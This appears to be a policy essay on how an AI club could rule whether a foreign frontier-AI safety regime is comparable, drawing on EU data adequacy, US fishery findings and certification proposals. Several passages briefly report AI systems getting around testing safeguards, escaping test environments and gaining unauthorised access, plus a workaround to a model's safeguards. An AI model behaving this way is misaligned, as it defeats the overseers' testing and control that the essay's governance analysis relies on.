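# Who should judge whether a foreign AI safety regime is comparable: importing states, club secretariats, peer review or AI safety institutes

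## What does a ruling on another country's AI rules decide, and who could make it?

A comparability ruling is a formal decision on whether a foreign country's AI safety regime protects people well enough to give that country's developers access to a market. A regime is a country's AI safety laws together with the bodies that apply and enforce them. The laws that matter most cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities may endanger public safety. Rulings would be needed if several states formed a club that gave members and approved outsiders better market access than others, and made safety the condition of entry. No such club appears to exist for AI as of December 2026. States already judge one another's rules on data protection, fishing, tax, money laundering and aviation, and most of the evidence about who should judge comes from those fields.

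A club that cares about safety has to form a view of how other countries govern their developers, because testing each foreign model before letting it in would miss any danger that arises before a model goes on sale. Testing would have the advantage of judging a careful developer in a badly governed country on its own model, but it would repeat tests that the developer's home authorities may already have run. In September 2026 the leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A system that breaks out of a developer's test environment can attack a foreign network before anyone has sold it, and only the authorities where the developer works can readily inspect the laboratory or order it to stop. Ho, Barnhart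 and colleagues argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a state's own regulation may not manage the risk even on its own territory, because AI products and the harm from accidents and misuse both cross borders.

A favourable ruling would let club members rely on the assessed country to test and supervise its own developers. It could be broad, or it could cover only one class of models for a few years on stated conditions. After an unfavourable ruling, the club might close its market to that country's developers, or it might let them seek approval for each model, which would cost more and take longer. Either ruling would apply to the whole country, so it would affect careful and careless developers alike.

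### Five jobs inside one ruling

Ho and colleagues separated several functions of international AI governance, among them setting safety standards, supporting their implementation and monitoring compliance through audits and certificates, and they noted that institutions could divide these in more than one way. A comparability ruling also comes apart, into five jobs:

1. Setting the test. Somebody has to decide whether a foreign regime must match the club's rules clause by clause or only reach the same level of safety by its own route.
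2. Gathering evidence, which means reading statutes, interviewing regulators and testing models.
3. Judging, in the narrow sense of applying the test to the evidence.
4. Deciding the consequence: full access, access on conditions, a deadline for repairs, exclusion.
5. Reviewing the result when the assessed state, or a company, says that it is wrong.

The adjudicator is the body that does the third job. It need not do the other four, and assuming that it must causes much confusion. A laboratory with excellent testers can gather evidence about models without a mandate to close a market, while ministers can close a market but few of them can understand a test report. If one body does everything, a country that loses cannot tell whether it failed the test or lost a political argument, because the people who found the facts also had an interest in the outcome. Splitting the work also has drawbacks,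 since each handover takes time and people who write a test without having to apply it may ask for evidence that nobody can collect.

### Three kinds of evidence

The written law is the easiest evidence to get. An assessor can establish in a few weeks whether developers must test models before release and whether a regulator has the power to stop them. Enforcement is harder to assess because the evidence lies in budgets, staff numbers, inspections, penalties and releases that a regulator delayed, and the assessed state holds most of those records. Assessors in other fields make a related distinction between technical compliance (whether the required rules exist on paper) and effectiveness (whether they produce the intended results).

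The behaviour of models released under a regime is separate evidence, some of which an outsider can collect alone. This evidence may soon be easier to find. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. The evaluations are to focus on loss of control over AI systems and on malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may know things about a developer that its home regulator has missed or does not want to disclose.

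Model behaviour is easy to misread, though. A model may be safe because its developer is careful, in which case its safety is little evidence about the regime, and another developer in the same country may be reckless. A country that requires developers to report every serious failure will look worse on incident counts than one that requires no reporting. And if some systems can get around the safeguards in their own tests, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. An adjudicator therefore needs all three kinds of evidence, and must use them together to judge whether the law, as officials enforced it, changed what the developer did.

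### Four candidates

An importing state can rule alone, by making a unilateral finding. The European Union counts as a single importer here because it acts as one market. An importing state has officials, courts and control of its own border, but its domestic companies might want foreign rivals kept out.

A secretariat, the permanent staff of a club or international organisation, could rule for every member at once. The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries in this way.

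In peer review, officials from several states assess another state using an agreed method, and the group adopts the final report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has long used this practice.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links government bodies that study and test AI models. According to a UK government press release, world leaders agreed to the network at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit so that the institutes could share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. That task is very different from ruling on countries' AI rules.

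### Five criteria

**Expertise** is the ability to handle all three kinds of evidence. Assessing it means checking who on the staff can read the assessed state's law, who has supervised an industry before, and who can run a dangerous-capability test or spot a bad one. It also means checking access, because even a skilled tester can contribute little if no developer has to admit them.

**Legitimacy** covers voice, fair procedure and sound results, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy. Rulings often have some of these without the others. Voice means that the assessed state, and other countries the ruling affects, had a say in the test or the decision. Fair procedure requires a published test, a chance to answer the evidence, written reasons and equal treatment of similar cases. Results are sound if regimes that passed go on to prevent harm and regimes that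 failed really were deficient. A club may give each member a vote but the assessed state none, while a technical body that decides in private may get the answer right and persuade nobody. Voice also depends on capacity, and the Call for Control asked that countries across all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

**Capture** occurs when a ruling serves the interests of a firm, industry or government instead of following the stated test. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had been pressing the EU, with tariffs and other measures, to ease digital regulations that the biggest American technology companies oppose. A European official judging the American regime would presumably face the same pressure. A check for capture should cover who pays the adjudicator, who supplies its evidence, who can retaliate against it, and whether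 powerful and weak states with similar records get the same ruling.

**Appeal rights** depend on who may challenge a ruling and what the second judge may do. The second judge may decide the question afresh (a merits appeal) or check only whether the first judge followed fair procedure and the law (procedural review). Under procedural review, a ruling based on a misreading of a model test could survive as long as the first judge held the right hearings. It also matters whether market access continues during the challenge.

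**Speed** includes both the time from application to first ruling and the time from a relevant change to a revised ruling. The second probably matters more for frontier AI, because an approval based on last year's models may also let in this year's, which nobody considered. Hearings, model tests and appeals all take time, so there is a tradeoff between speed and the other criteria.

### Two ways to be wrong

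Suppose one country's AI statute requires testing before release, but its regulator has six staff and no access to models. Its neighbour has no AI statute and relies on its existing finance, health and infrastructure regulators, which have real powers and use them. Models developed there do well in independent tests. An adjudicator who reads only the law would wrongly admit the first country and exclude the second.

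The second country is realistic. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers from the group of major economies supported applying existing sector-specific frameworks to emerging technologies where appropriate, and limiting new regulation to matters that existing law cannot adequately address. A government that followed this advice could have very little law that mentions AI. Its regime might still be sound, or it might be an excuse for doing nothing, and only evidence of enforcement and model behaviour would show which. The ministers also favoured outcome-oriented standards that let governments meet regulatory goals through different technical approaches, which supports testing whether a foreign regime provides equal safety rather than whether its clauses match.

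Wrongly admitting a weak regime puts users in every club country at risk at once, and it may attract developers who want approval without much supervision. Wrongly shutting out a sound regime deprives those users of products and gives the assessed state a grievance. Business Standard reported that in June 2026 Washington temporarily barred foreign access, including by US allies, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The supplier's government cut off access in that case, but a club that refused a major AI producer could impose a similar loss on its own users. Refusing sound regimes also damages the club's purpose, because market access is the incentive a club can offer, and states have less reason to adopt good rules if those rules don't earn it. Ho and colleagues listed the difficulty of giving states an incentive to participate among the main challenges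 for an international standards body.

A stricter test will reduce wrongful admissions and increase wrongful refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes more time.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026 at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles mention neither AI nor new regulatory bodies, though Business Standard described them as non-binding guidelines under which members should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance. That reading seems to rest on the principles' preference for existing frameworks and their call to preserve national sovereignty. In a separate statement the same day, G20 ministers (2026) affirmed that consumers will determine through free market competition which AI models best meet their needs, and, in a passage on supply chains, undertook to address unnecessary market access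 barriers. Opponents of an AI club can cite both points. Its supporters can cite the ministers' interest in comparing standards between trading partners and cutting duplicate testing, which is roughly what a good comparability ruling achieves. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles for formal adoption at their December summit in Doral, Florida.

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models followed nineteen days after Chapel Hill, with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye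 belong to the G20 and also signed the Call, so their governments apparently saw no conflict with the Carolina Principles, or took neither text as much of a constraint. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed a day after the launch, as Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Call binds nobody and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories also did not specify whether the institution would verify the conduct of companies or of states, which is what matters for a comparability ruling.

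Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr came closer to proposing a club in October, in a commentary for Project Syndicate. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they argued that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. By then more than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call for Control. In PYMNTS's summary, the conditions apply to AI companies, and the proposal neither requires a ruling on foreign regimes nor names a judge. But it would soon require some judgement of those regimes anyway. If an American auditor clears a model for sale in India, someone has to decide whether to trust that auditor, which depends partly on who supervises auditors in the United States.

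The Paris call followed on 9 November. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Leaders from the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary joined the talks, but none of their governments signed. The news agency dpa-AFX noted in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) that the list of participants included no official EU representative. The EU's absence is awkward for any plan that involves market access, because four of the six signatory states take part in its single market (Finland, France and the Netherlands as EU members, Norway through the European Economic Area) and could not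 easily set terms of entry by themselves.

The Paris commitments deal with the first two of the five jobs. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, which would draw on the institute network's work, and developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. No one agreed to judge countries, decide consequences or hear appeals. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. The companies' signatures help with expertise, since developers know their models best, but they also give the companies a part in designing their own evaluation. Libnanews also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could take different approaches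 to monitoring models. If they do, an adjudicator will have to compare regimes that look quite different.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to develop a coordinated safety agenda before the Geneva AI Summit in June of that year.

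## How does an importing state judge a foreign regime on its own?

An importing state can judge a foreign regime without a treaty or a partner. Governments have done this for years in other fields. Two of their procedures, the EU's rulings on foreign data protection and the US rulings on foreign fisheries, are public enough to follow from application to result.

### Data protection: the EU's adequacy decisions

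When a European company sends customer records to a server abroad, EU privacy law normally requires it to arrange legal safeguards for the transfer. An adequacy decision removes that requirement for a given destination. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can make such a decision under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it can cover a whole country, one territory or a single sector. The decision is binding, and data within its scope can then flow freely to the country concerned, according to *Adequacy decision* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators.

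The test is whether protection abroad is "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, a phrase from a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Foreign law may use different means as long as people end up about as well protected. Under Article 45, the Commission must consider the rule of law, privacy legislation, police and intelligence agencies' access to data, and the country's international commitments. It must also consider whether an independent regulator exists and functions effectively. The test therefore covers effectiveness as well as technical compliance, although the Commission has to judge effectiveness from outside.

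An importing state begins by assessing the foreign regime, which often involves negotiation. Before the EU recognised Japan in 2019, the Japanese government agreed to apply additional safeguards to data arriving from the EU and made commitments about its own authorities' access to that data, as EUbusiness reported. Japan was assessing the EU's rules under a similar procedure at the same time. The United States went further and created a Data Protection Review Court, which can investigate complaints from Europeans and order binding remedies. The Commission counted the new court among the American safeguards when it drafted a favourable decision in December 2022, according to IEU Monitoring (2022). Both countries changed their regimes to pass the assessment, which is the effect an AI club would hope for.

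The Commission then sends its draft to the EDPB. When the UK's findings came up for renewal in 2025, the Commission examined a new British data law and concluded that the UK's safeguards were still essentially equivalent, as SCL's *European Commission starts process to maintain free and safe data flows* (2025) recorded in July. The EDPB published its opinions on the two drafts in October. These opinions come from privacy regulators but are advisory.

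A committee of member state representatives votes next, by qualified majority (at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). The Commission cannot adopt a draft that the committee votes down. After adoption, the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, may at any time ask the Commission to maintain, amend or withdraw the decision, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*. The assessed country can argue its case throughout but has no vote.

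The GDPR also requires a review at least every four years. In one review, the Commission re-examined eleven decisions made under an older law, including those for Argentina, Canada, Israel and the Isle of Man. All eleven passed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB recommendations on European Commission review of the adequacy of safeguards* noted. This may mean that the original decisions were good and that the countries kept their laws up to date. It may also mean that officials dislike cutting off data flows on which businesses depend. The Court of Justice has evidently been stricter than the Commission, since it has annulled two earlier findings in favour of the United States.

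### Fisheries: the US comparability findings

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act bans imports of fish caught in ways that kill or seriously injure marine mammals in excess of US standards. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries), part of the Department of Commerce, applies the ban. Its 2016 rule, *Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions of the Marine Mammal Protection Act*, lets fish from a listed foreign fishery into the United States only if the harvesting nation has applied for and received a comparability finding.

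Each finding covers one fishery, such as a gillnet fishery for one species in one area, so a nation can pass for some of its catch and fail for the rest. NOAA Fisheries first sorts the fisheries by risk. About 1,100 are "exempt" because they have little or no known contact with marine mammals, and about 1,400 are "export" fisheries, which face the full test. If a government supplies too little information to classify a fishery, the agency treats it as an export fishery.

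Foreign governments apply through an online database. The agency's notice of its decisions, *Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions* (2025), lists ten items that they had to provide for each fishery, including the target species, the gear, the area and season, the marine mammals present, their estimated numbers, the annual deaths, the monitoring programme, the measures to reduce accidental catch (bycatch), and copies of the relevant laws. Many governments had never counted their dolphins. Cole (2025) explained in *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings*, the memorandum that recommended the decisions, that the agency built a table of published population figures to help applicants fill the gaps.

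Where a nation had population figures but no bycatch limit of its own, the database calculated one with the American formula:

limit = minimum population × recovery factor × half the maximum growth rate

The recovery factor lowers the limit for stocks in poor condition. For a stock of at least 1,000 dolphins that can grow by 4% a year, with a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 10 deaths a year. The database then added up the average deaths from all the nation's fisheries affecting the stock and compared the total with the limit.

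Officials judged each application in two steps. First, a nation had to show that it prohibited the intentional killing of marine mammals in commercial fishing, or that it could reliably certify that its exports did not involve such killing. Nations that could do neither failed at once. The others then had to show that their export fisheries had a regulatory programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, meaning that it achieved comparable results by whatever mechanism. In this second step, the agency concentrated on dangerous gear, especially gillnets, used without protective measures near endangered or fast-declining stocks. It did not treat a breach of the calculated limit as an automatic failure. Cole wrote that staff exercised considerable judgment and took account of each nation's resources.

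Two of the agency's choices about evidence limited what it could learn. Officials often worked from translated statutes and deferred to each nation's interpretation of its own law. They also disregarded information from third parties, such as conservation groups, that arrived outside the formal comment periods. The agency consulted its own scientists and files, but much of the record came from the governments it was assessing, which had an interest in a favorable finding.

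In December 2024 and January 2025 the agency wrote to nations it expected to refuse in whole or in part, giving its reasons and inviting evidence in reply. It announced the final findings in September 2025, under a deadline set by a court settlement with environmental groups. This was the first time it had judged all 135 exporting nations at once. The memorandum also estimated the trade involved.

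| Finding | Nations | Seafood exports to the US in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All fisheries accepted | 89 | About $13 billion (52% of imports) |
| Some fisheries refused | 34 | About $11.8 billion (47%), of which about $3.6 billion related to refused fisheries |
| All fisheries refused | 8 | About $12.8 million (0.05%) |
| No application, so all refused | 4 | Small; Venezuela, the largest, had 0.4% |

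The agency refused 240 fisheries from 46 nations, out of roughly 2,500 fisheries, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*. The statute requires the government to ban imports of fish from any fishery the agency refuses. The bans began on 1 January 2026, and refused nations could reapply from that date. By July 2026 New Caledonia, Grenada, Ireland and Suriname had reapplied and won approval for all their fisheries. The agency had also cleared swimming crab fisheries in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam after a court told it to reconsider them.

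Both importers and domestic producers objected to the findings. Heron Point Seafood and other importers sued to overturn the bans (*Complaint*, 2025), while domestic producers thought the agency was too soft. In *Marine Mammal Protection Act NOAA Fisheries Lets Foreign Fishermen Off Easy*, the Southern Shrimp Alliance objected that Peru's shrimp fishery had passed despite having no observer programme, and that most of the banned seafood came from small suppliers that barely exported to the United States. The latter objection is true of the eight nations that failed completely, but it overlooks the partial refusals, which affected about a seventh of American seafood imports by value and included large suppliers such as China, Ecuador, Indonesia and Vietnam.

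### What an AI importer could copy

Several features of fishery findings would transfer to frontier AI with little change. A ruling could cover one class of models, as a fishery finding covers one kind of fishing. This would reduce the problem of a single verdict treating careful and careless developers alike. An importer could place the burden of proof on the applicant and apply the stricter test to any class of models it knows too little about. It could also issue a provisional refusal, with reasons, before the final one.

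The same arithmetic would not work for AI safety regimes. A fisheries official can compare ten permitted deaths with fourteen actual ones, even if both numbers are rough. Nobody has a comparable limit for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, and the events that matter most may not have happened yet. An official assessing a foreign AI regime would depend far more on the kind of judgment that NOAA Fisheries used where it lacked data.

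Both procedures also depend on a domestic standard. The Commission compares foreign privacy law with the GDPR, and NOAA Fisheries compares foreign programmes with its own. The domestic programme need not be perfect. The United States has hundreds of fisheries but only six formal plans to reduce marine mammal deaths, covering 32 stocks, and Cole acknowledged that American efforts vary considerably between fisheries. But an importer with no regime of its own would have nothing to compare foreign regimes with. The EU has its AI Act, which puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The United States would find the comparison harder. Gold (2026) observed in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Anthropic's dispute with Washington had underscored the lack of a consistent American framework for AI.

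### The Swiss stock exchanges

Both procedures officially assess whether the foreign regime is good enough, but an importing government may care more about what it can get in return for approving it. The clearest example is in financial regulation, where the Commission also decides whether foreign rules are equivalent to its own.

Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to trade most EU-listed shares on EU venues or on foreign exchanges whose rules the European Commission considers equivalent. This mattered to Switzerland because many large Swiss companies' shares also trade in the EU, and EU firms account for much of the trading in large Swiss companies. In December 2017 the Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges for only one year, while recognising exchanges in the United States, Australia and Hong Kong with no expiry date. It openly tied any Swiss extension to progress on a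 separate treaty about Switzerland's overall relationship with the single market. It granted one six-month extension, then let the recognition lapse at the end of June 2019 when the Swiss government still had not approved the treaty.

The Commission recognised Swiss exchange rules in 2017, but the same rules lost recognition in 2019 because of an unrelated dispute. The Commission had not found that Swiss exchanges had become less safe or Swiss supervisors less competent.

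The refusal failed as a way to pressure Switzerland, which banned EU venues from trading Swiss shares. The EU's restriction applied only to shares that traded regularly in the EU, so European firms could keep buying Swiss shares in Zurich, and business moved there. The Swiss government abandoned the treaty talks in 2021. The UK had kept most of the EU's financial rulebook after leaving, so its test was nearly the same as the EU's, but it recognised the Swiss exchanges in February 2021.

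A state importing AI could likewise refuse to rule a sound regime comparable until the foreign government gave way on tariffs or defence spending. An importer under threat could just as easily approve a regime it considers weak.

How much an importing state can bargain over approval depends partly on its law. NOAA Fisheries must ban fish from a fishery that fails its test and has no power to trade approval for a concession elsewhere, although it did postpone the whole scheme three times. The European Commission can withhold a favourable decision on financial equivalence, or grant one for a limited time, for broader policy reasons. A statute that fixed both the test and the consequence of failing it would reduce bargaining, but it would also prevent the importing state from making sensible exceptions.

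### Washington's "trusted partners"

The closest thing so far to a unilateral finding on frontier AI came from an exporting state, the United States. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after the US government imposed export controls on national security grounds (date from Gokkoyun 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gold reported that the government acted after a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Mythos was feared for its skill at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic called the workarounds simple and said that other public models had similar ones.

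The controls hurt allies immediately. Anthropic had been giving Mythos to organisations in more than fifteen countries to search their own systems for weaknesses. When Group of Seven (G7) leaders met at Evian-les-Bains three days later, several delegations raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, the delegations spoke mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, and one diplomat said that the partners could be countries or companies. On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a contrary report that the administration would refuse its G7 allies. The next day the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress within weeks. Japan Today reported his argument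 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment.

No government announced who would choose the partners. In practice the United States government would almost certainly have chosen them, probably through the Commerce Department, since Lutnick was handling the talks and his department administered the controls. No one published the criteria either. A partner might have needed good cybersecurity, a military alliance with the United States, tight control over who used the model, or simply good relations with the White House.

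The phrase soon appeared in a narrower setting when, on 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to some "trusted partners", according to a letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Gokkoyun and the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) both described those partners as American organisations. Four days later the department lifted the controls altogether, and the G7 scheme lost its immediate purpose less than two weeks after the summit ended. It is unclear whether the governments pursued it further. Business Standard reported that by September no lasting US restriction prevented American developers from sharing their AI, even with Chinese customers.

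Washington decided who could receive American models without ruling on any foreign country's safety regime. Countries lost access on the same day whether they had excellent AI laws or none, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Washington examined any country's regime.

The episode is still relevant to how a government behaves when it decides alone. The Commerce Department also houses NOAA Fisheries, which had asked 135 nations for the same ten items, given reasons before refusing any applicant and published a report on each one. The department followed no comparable public procedure for Anthropic's models. Congress and a series of lawsuits had forced the fisheries officials to follow a procedure, but nothing similar constrained the officials who dealt with AI. A club that leaves rulings to importing states should therefore care less about which department decides than about whether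 a law makes that department publish its test and reasons.

The restrictions also showed that any state that rejects the safety regime of a country it depends on for AI risks having that country's government cut off its supply. In June 2026, the US government needed only an order to cut off supply.

### Expertise, voice and domestic industry

A large importer starts with much more expertise than most alternatives. It employs lawyers who can read foreign statutes, regulators who know from experience how companies evade rules, and customs or market authorities that can enforce the result. NOAA Fisheries could classify 2,500 fisheries because it has long managed American ones. For AI, the importer would need to hire from the small pool of people who can test frontier models, and it would need access to laboratories in another jurisdiction. A developer that wants to sell to hundreds of millions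 of people has a reason to grant that access, but the importer can't use its market power to compel a foreign government to share what its inspectors know.

Legitimacy is weaker because, under both procedures, assessed states can be heard but have no say in the test or the decision. The American findings compared poor countries' fisheries with a programme designed for American waters, and some applicants lacked the money to count the animals in question. NOAA Fisheries made allowances for that and published its reasoning for each applicant. A refused government can therefore see what to contest or fix, which may make it more willing to accept the verdict. Grenada's fisheries went from outright refusal to full approval in a little over six months.

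The importing state also has its own companies to protect. American commercial fishermen supported the import rule because they wanted foreign competitors to bear the same costs. NOAA announced the 2025 findings under the headline *NOAA Fisheries Bolsters American Seafood Industry with New Import Provisions*, according to a repost by US Harbors (2025). In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce, which oversees NOAA, released a plan to expand domestic production. Lutnick promised an industry built by Americans, "not by foreign imports", according to the department's *Trump Administration Releases America First Seafood Strategy* (2026). A foreign government could reasonably doubt that the department would judge foreign fisheries impartially.

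However, the results do not look like plain protectionism. The agency passed about nine in ten fisheries, and the shrimp producers who stood to gain from refusals complained that it had passed too many. Importers, restaurants and consumers wanted the fish, so they had an interest in approvals.

In data protection, commercial pressure mostly favours approval, because refusing a country hurts thousands of European companies and benefits few. When the Commission proposed to renew its findings on the UK, Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, called data flows essential for many businesses, public authorities and individuals (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission starts process to maintain free and safe data flows*).

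For frontier AI, an importing state could judge a foreign regime too harshly or too leniently, depending on its domestic industry. A state with its own developers would hear from companies that want a rival shut out. A state without them would hear from banks, hospitals and software firms that want the best models quickly, whatever the regime behind them. That state would have no developers to protect, but it might still accept a dangerous regime as comparable.

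### The case for letting the importer decide

The best argument for unilateral findings is accountability. If an unsafe model enters a country and helps criminals attack its hospitals, the people harmed will ask their own government why it let the model in. They can vote that government out, but they have no such power over an international secretariat or a panel of foreign officials. A government that expects to be blamed for admitting an unsafe model also has a reason to examine the evidence carefully. Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of new technology, and a unilateral system lets each one choose. At the G7 lunch in June, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged democratic governments to decide how AI is governed and not to cede that responsibility to companies such as his.

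This argument is strong for products that cause harm only where they are sold, but weaker for frontier AI. A country that refuses a reckless developer's models remains exposed to attacks by people who use those models elsewhere, so the refusal protects its citizens only in part. Much of a refusal's value comes from the pressure it puts on the foreign regime, and that pressure may be slight if other importers keep their markets open. Officials in the importing state are also accountable only to its own voters. A wrongful refusal harms developers and workers in the assessed state, and the officials responsible may never hear from them.

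If twenty governments each judged the other nineteen's regimes independently, they would have to prepare 380 assessments, not counting revisions. They would probably disagree in some cases, as the EU and the UK did over Switzerland, and a developer might then face different lists of approved countries.

### A small importer without evaluators

Most countries could not run either procedure for frontier AI. A country of three million people may have a competent data protection office but nobody who can test a model for dangerous capabilities. It also has little leverage, because a developer that doesn't want to answer its questions can leave the market.

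A small importing state could adopt a larger importer's findings. The UK did something similar when it left the EU, keeping the Commission's existing adequacy decisions in force under its own law so that it had a list of approved countries from the first day. This takes almost no work, but the state also imports any politics behind the original ruling. A country that had copied the EU's list of recognised stock exchanges would have dropped the Swiss ones in 2019 over an unrelated treaty.

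A small importing state would do better to use a larger importer's evidence to reach its own verdict. NOAA Fisheries publishes its report on each applicant, so another government can see why a fishery failed and decide whether that reason matters to it. If the EU or another large importer published AI assessments in similar detail, leaving out what would help an attacker, a small ministry with a few good lawyers could judge a foreign regime for itself. The public repository of model evaluations promised in Paris would help for the same reason. But the ministry would still have to trust tests it could not repeat.

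A small importer could also apply the full test only to the models that its hospitals, power grid or government would use, and require applicants to pay for an independent evaluator that the importer chooses. This would spare the importer the cost but create a risk of capture, since evaluators who want repeat business may be reluctant to fail anyone.

Several small states could instead share evaluators and refuse access together, which would give them more leverage than any has alone. They would need to agree on one test, who hires the staff, and what happens when one government dislikes the result.

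## How would a club secretariat judge a foreign regime?

Small importers that pooled their evaluators would soon need permanent staff and a rule for turning the staff's findings into a decision. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, the most detailed plan for such a body, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify jurisdictions, in practice countries and their regulators, not AI companies or individual models. Its certificates would cover only civilian AI, excluding even dangerous models built under a government's direct authority for its army or intelligence services. Trager, Harack and colleagues hoped for worldwide membership but thought a smaller group might have to start first. They argued that a club of like-minded states could move faster and share secrets more readily, but would lose some legitimacy among outsiders.

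### What the staff would examine

An applicant would have to convince the IAIO that its statutes contained the international standards and that its authorities could reliably enforce them. The assessors would probably also check whether the regime achieved a defined set of outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force does for national controls on money laundering.

Trager and colleagues sketched one possible set of standards, based on licences. Developers would need a licence for each large model, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand how they planned to train it, on what data and on which hardware. They would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. They would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers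 and report customers who were training frontier models.

Licensing would apply to models trained with at least a fixed amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's review of recent treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. If the club had chosen 10²⁴, an applicant whose law started at 10²⁵ would fail a clause-by-clause comparison. It might still pass a test of equal safety if its regulator could also review smaller models that gave cause for concern. The secretariat's staff would need to know which test applied before making any visits.

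A country that has a few AI developers but no expert regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor those companies, while its own authorities kept the power to impose penalties. This would create a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would be certifying a regime that relied on the IAIO's inspectors. Trager and colleagues gave monitoring and certification to separate organs, but they also suggested that such a country might be cheaper to certify, and a cheaper assessment could easily be less thorough. A club that offered this service should have outside assessors judge the countries that use it.

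### How a certificate gets its force

The IAIO would rely on its member states for enforcement, because it could not itself fine a country or close its ports. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has no enforcement powers either. Its auditors examine how member states apply its rules, and a bad result matters because other states can detain a country's ships or refuse them entry. IAIO member states would pass laws barring AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain held a certificate. They could also stop exports of AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to jurisdictions without one.

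Trager and colleagues wanted the import rule to cover goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places, so it might apply to a car part that an engineer designed with a model from one of those places. A customs officer could not tell this by inspecting the part. They accepted that software is harder to control than physical goods. A club would probably have to begin with the models themselves and the companies that sell access to them.

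*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Ben Harack, 2024) describes two strengths of enforcement. In the basic form, participating countries choose whether to impose the trade restrictions. In the strong form, a country can't get a certificate until it has written the restrictions into its own law.

The difference matters because punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the punisher too. Suppose a country loses its certificate, and each of a club's 12 members would lose $100 million a year by cutting off trade with it. If the pressure works, all 12 benefit, including any that kept trading. Under the basic form, each government is therefore tempted to keep trading and let the others bear the cost, and if enough do this, there is no pressure. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

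Under the strong form, every member's law already contains the ban. A government that repealed it would save $100 million but lose its certificate, and with it perhaps $2 billion a year in sales to the other 11 members. To avoid enforcing the ban without losing those sales, it would have to persuade the other members to change the rules too. Joint action is hard to organise, which normally prevents enforcement but here would protect it.

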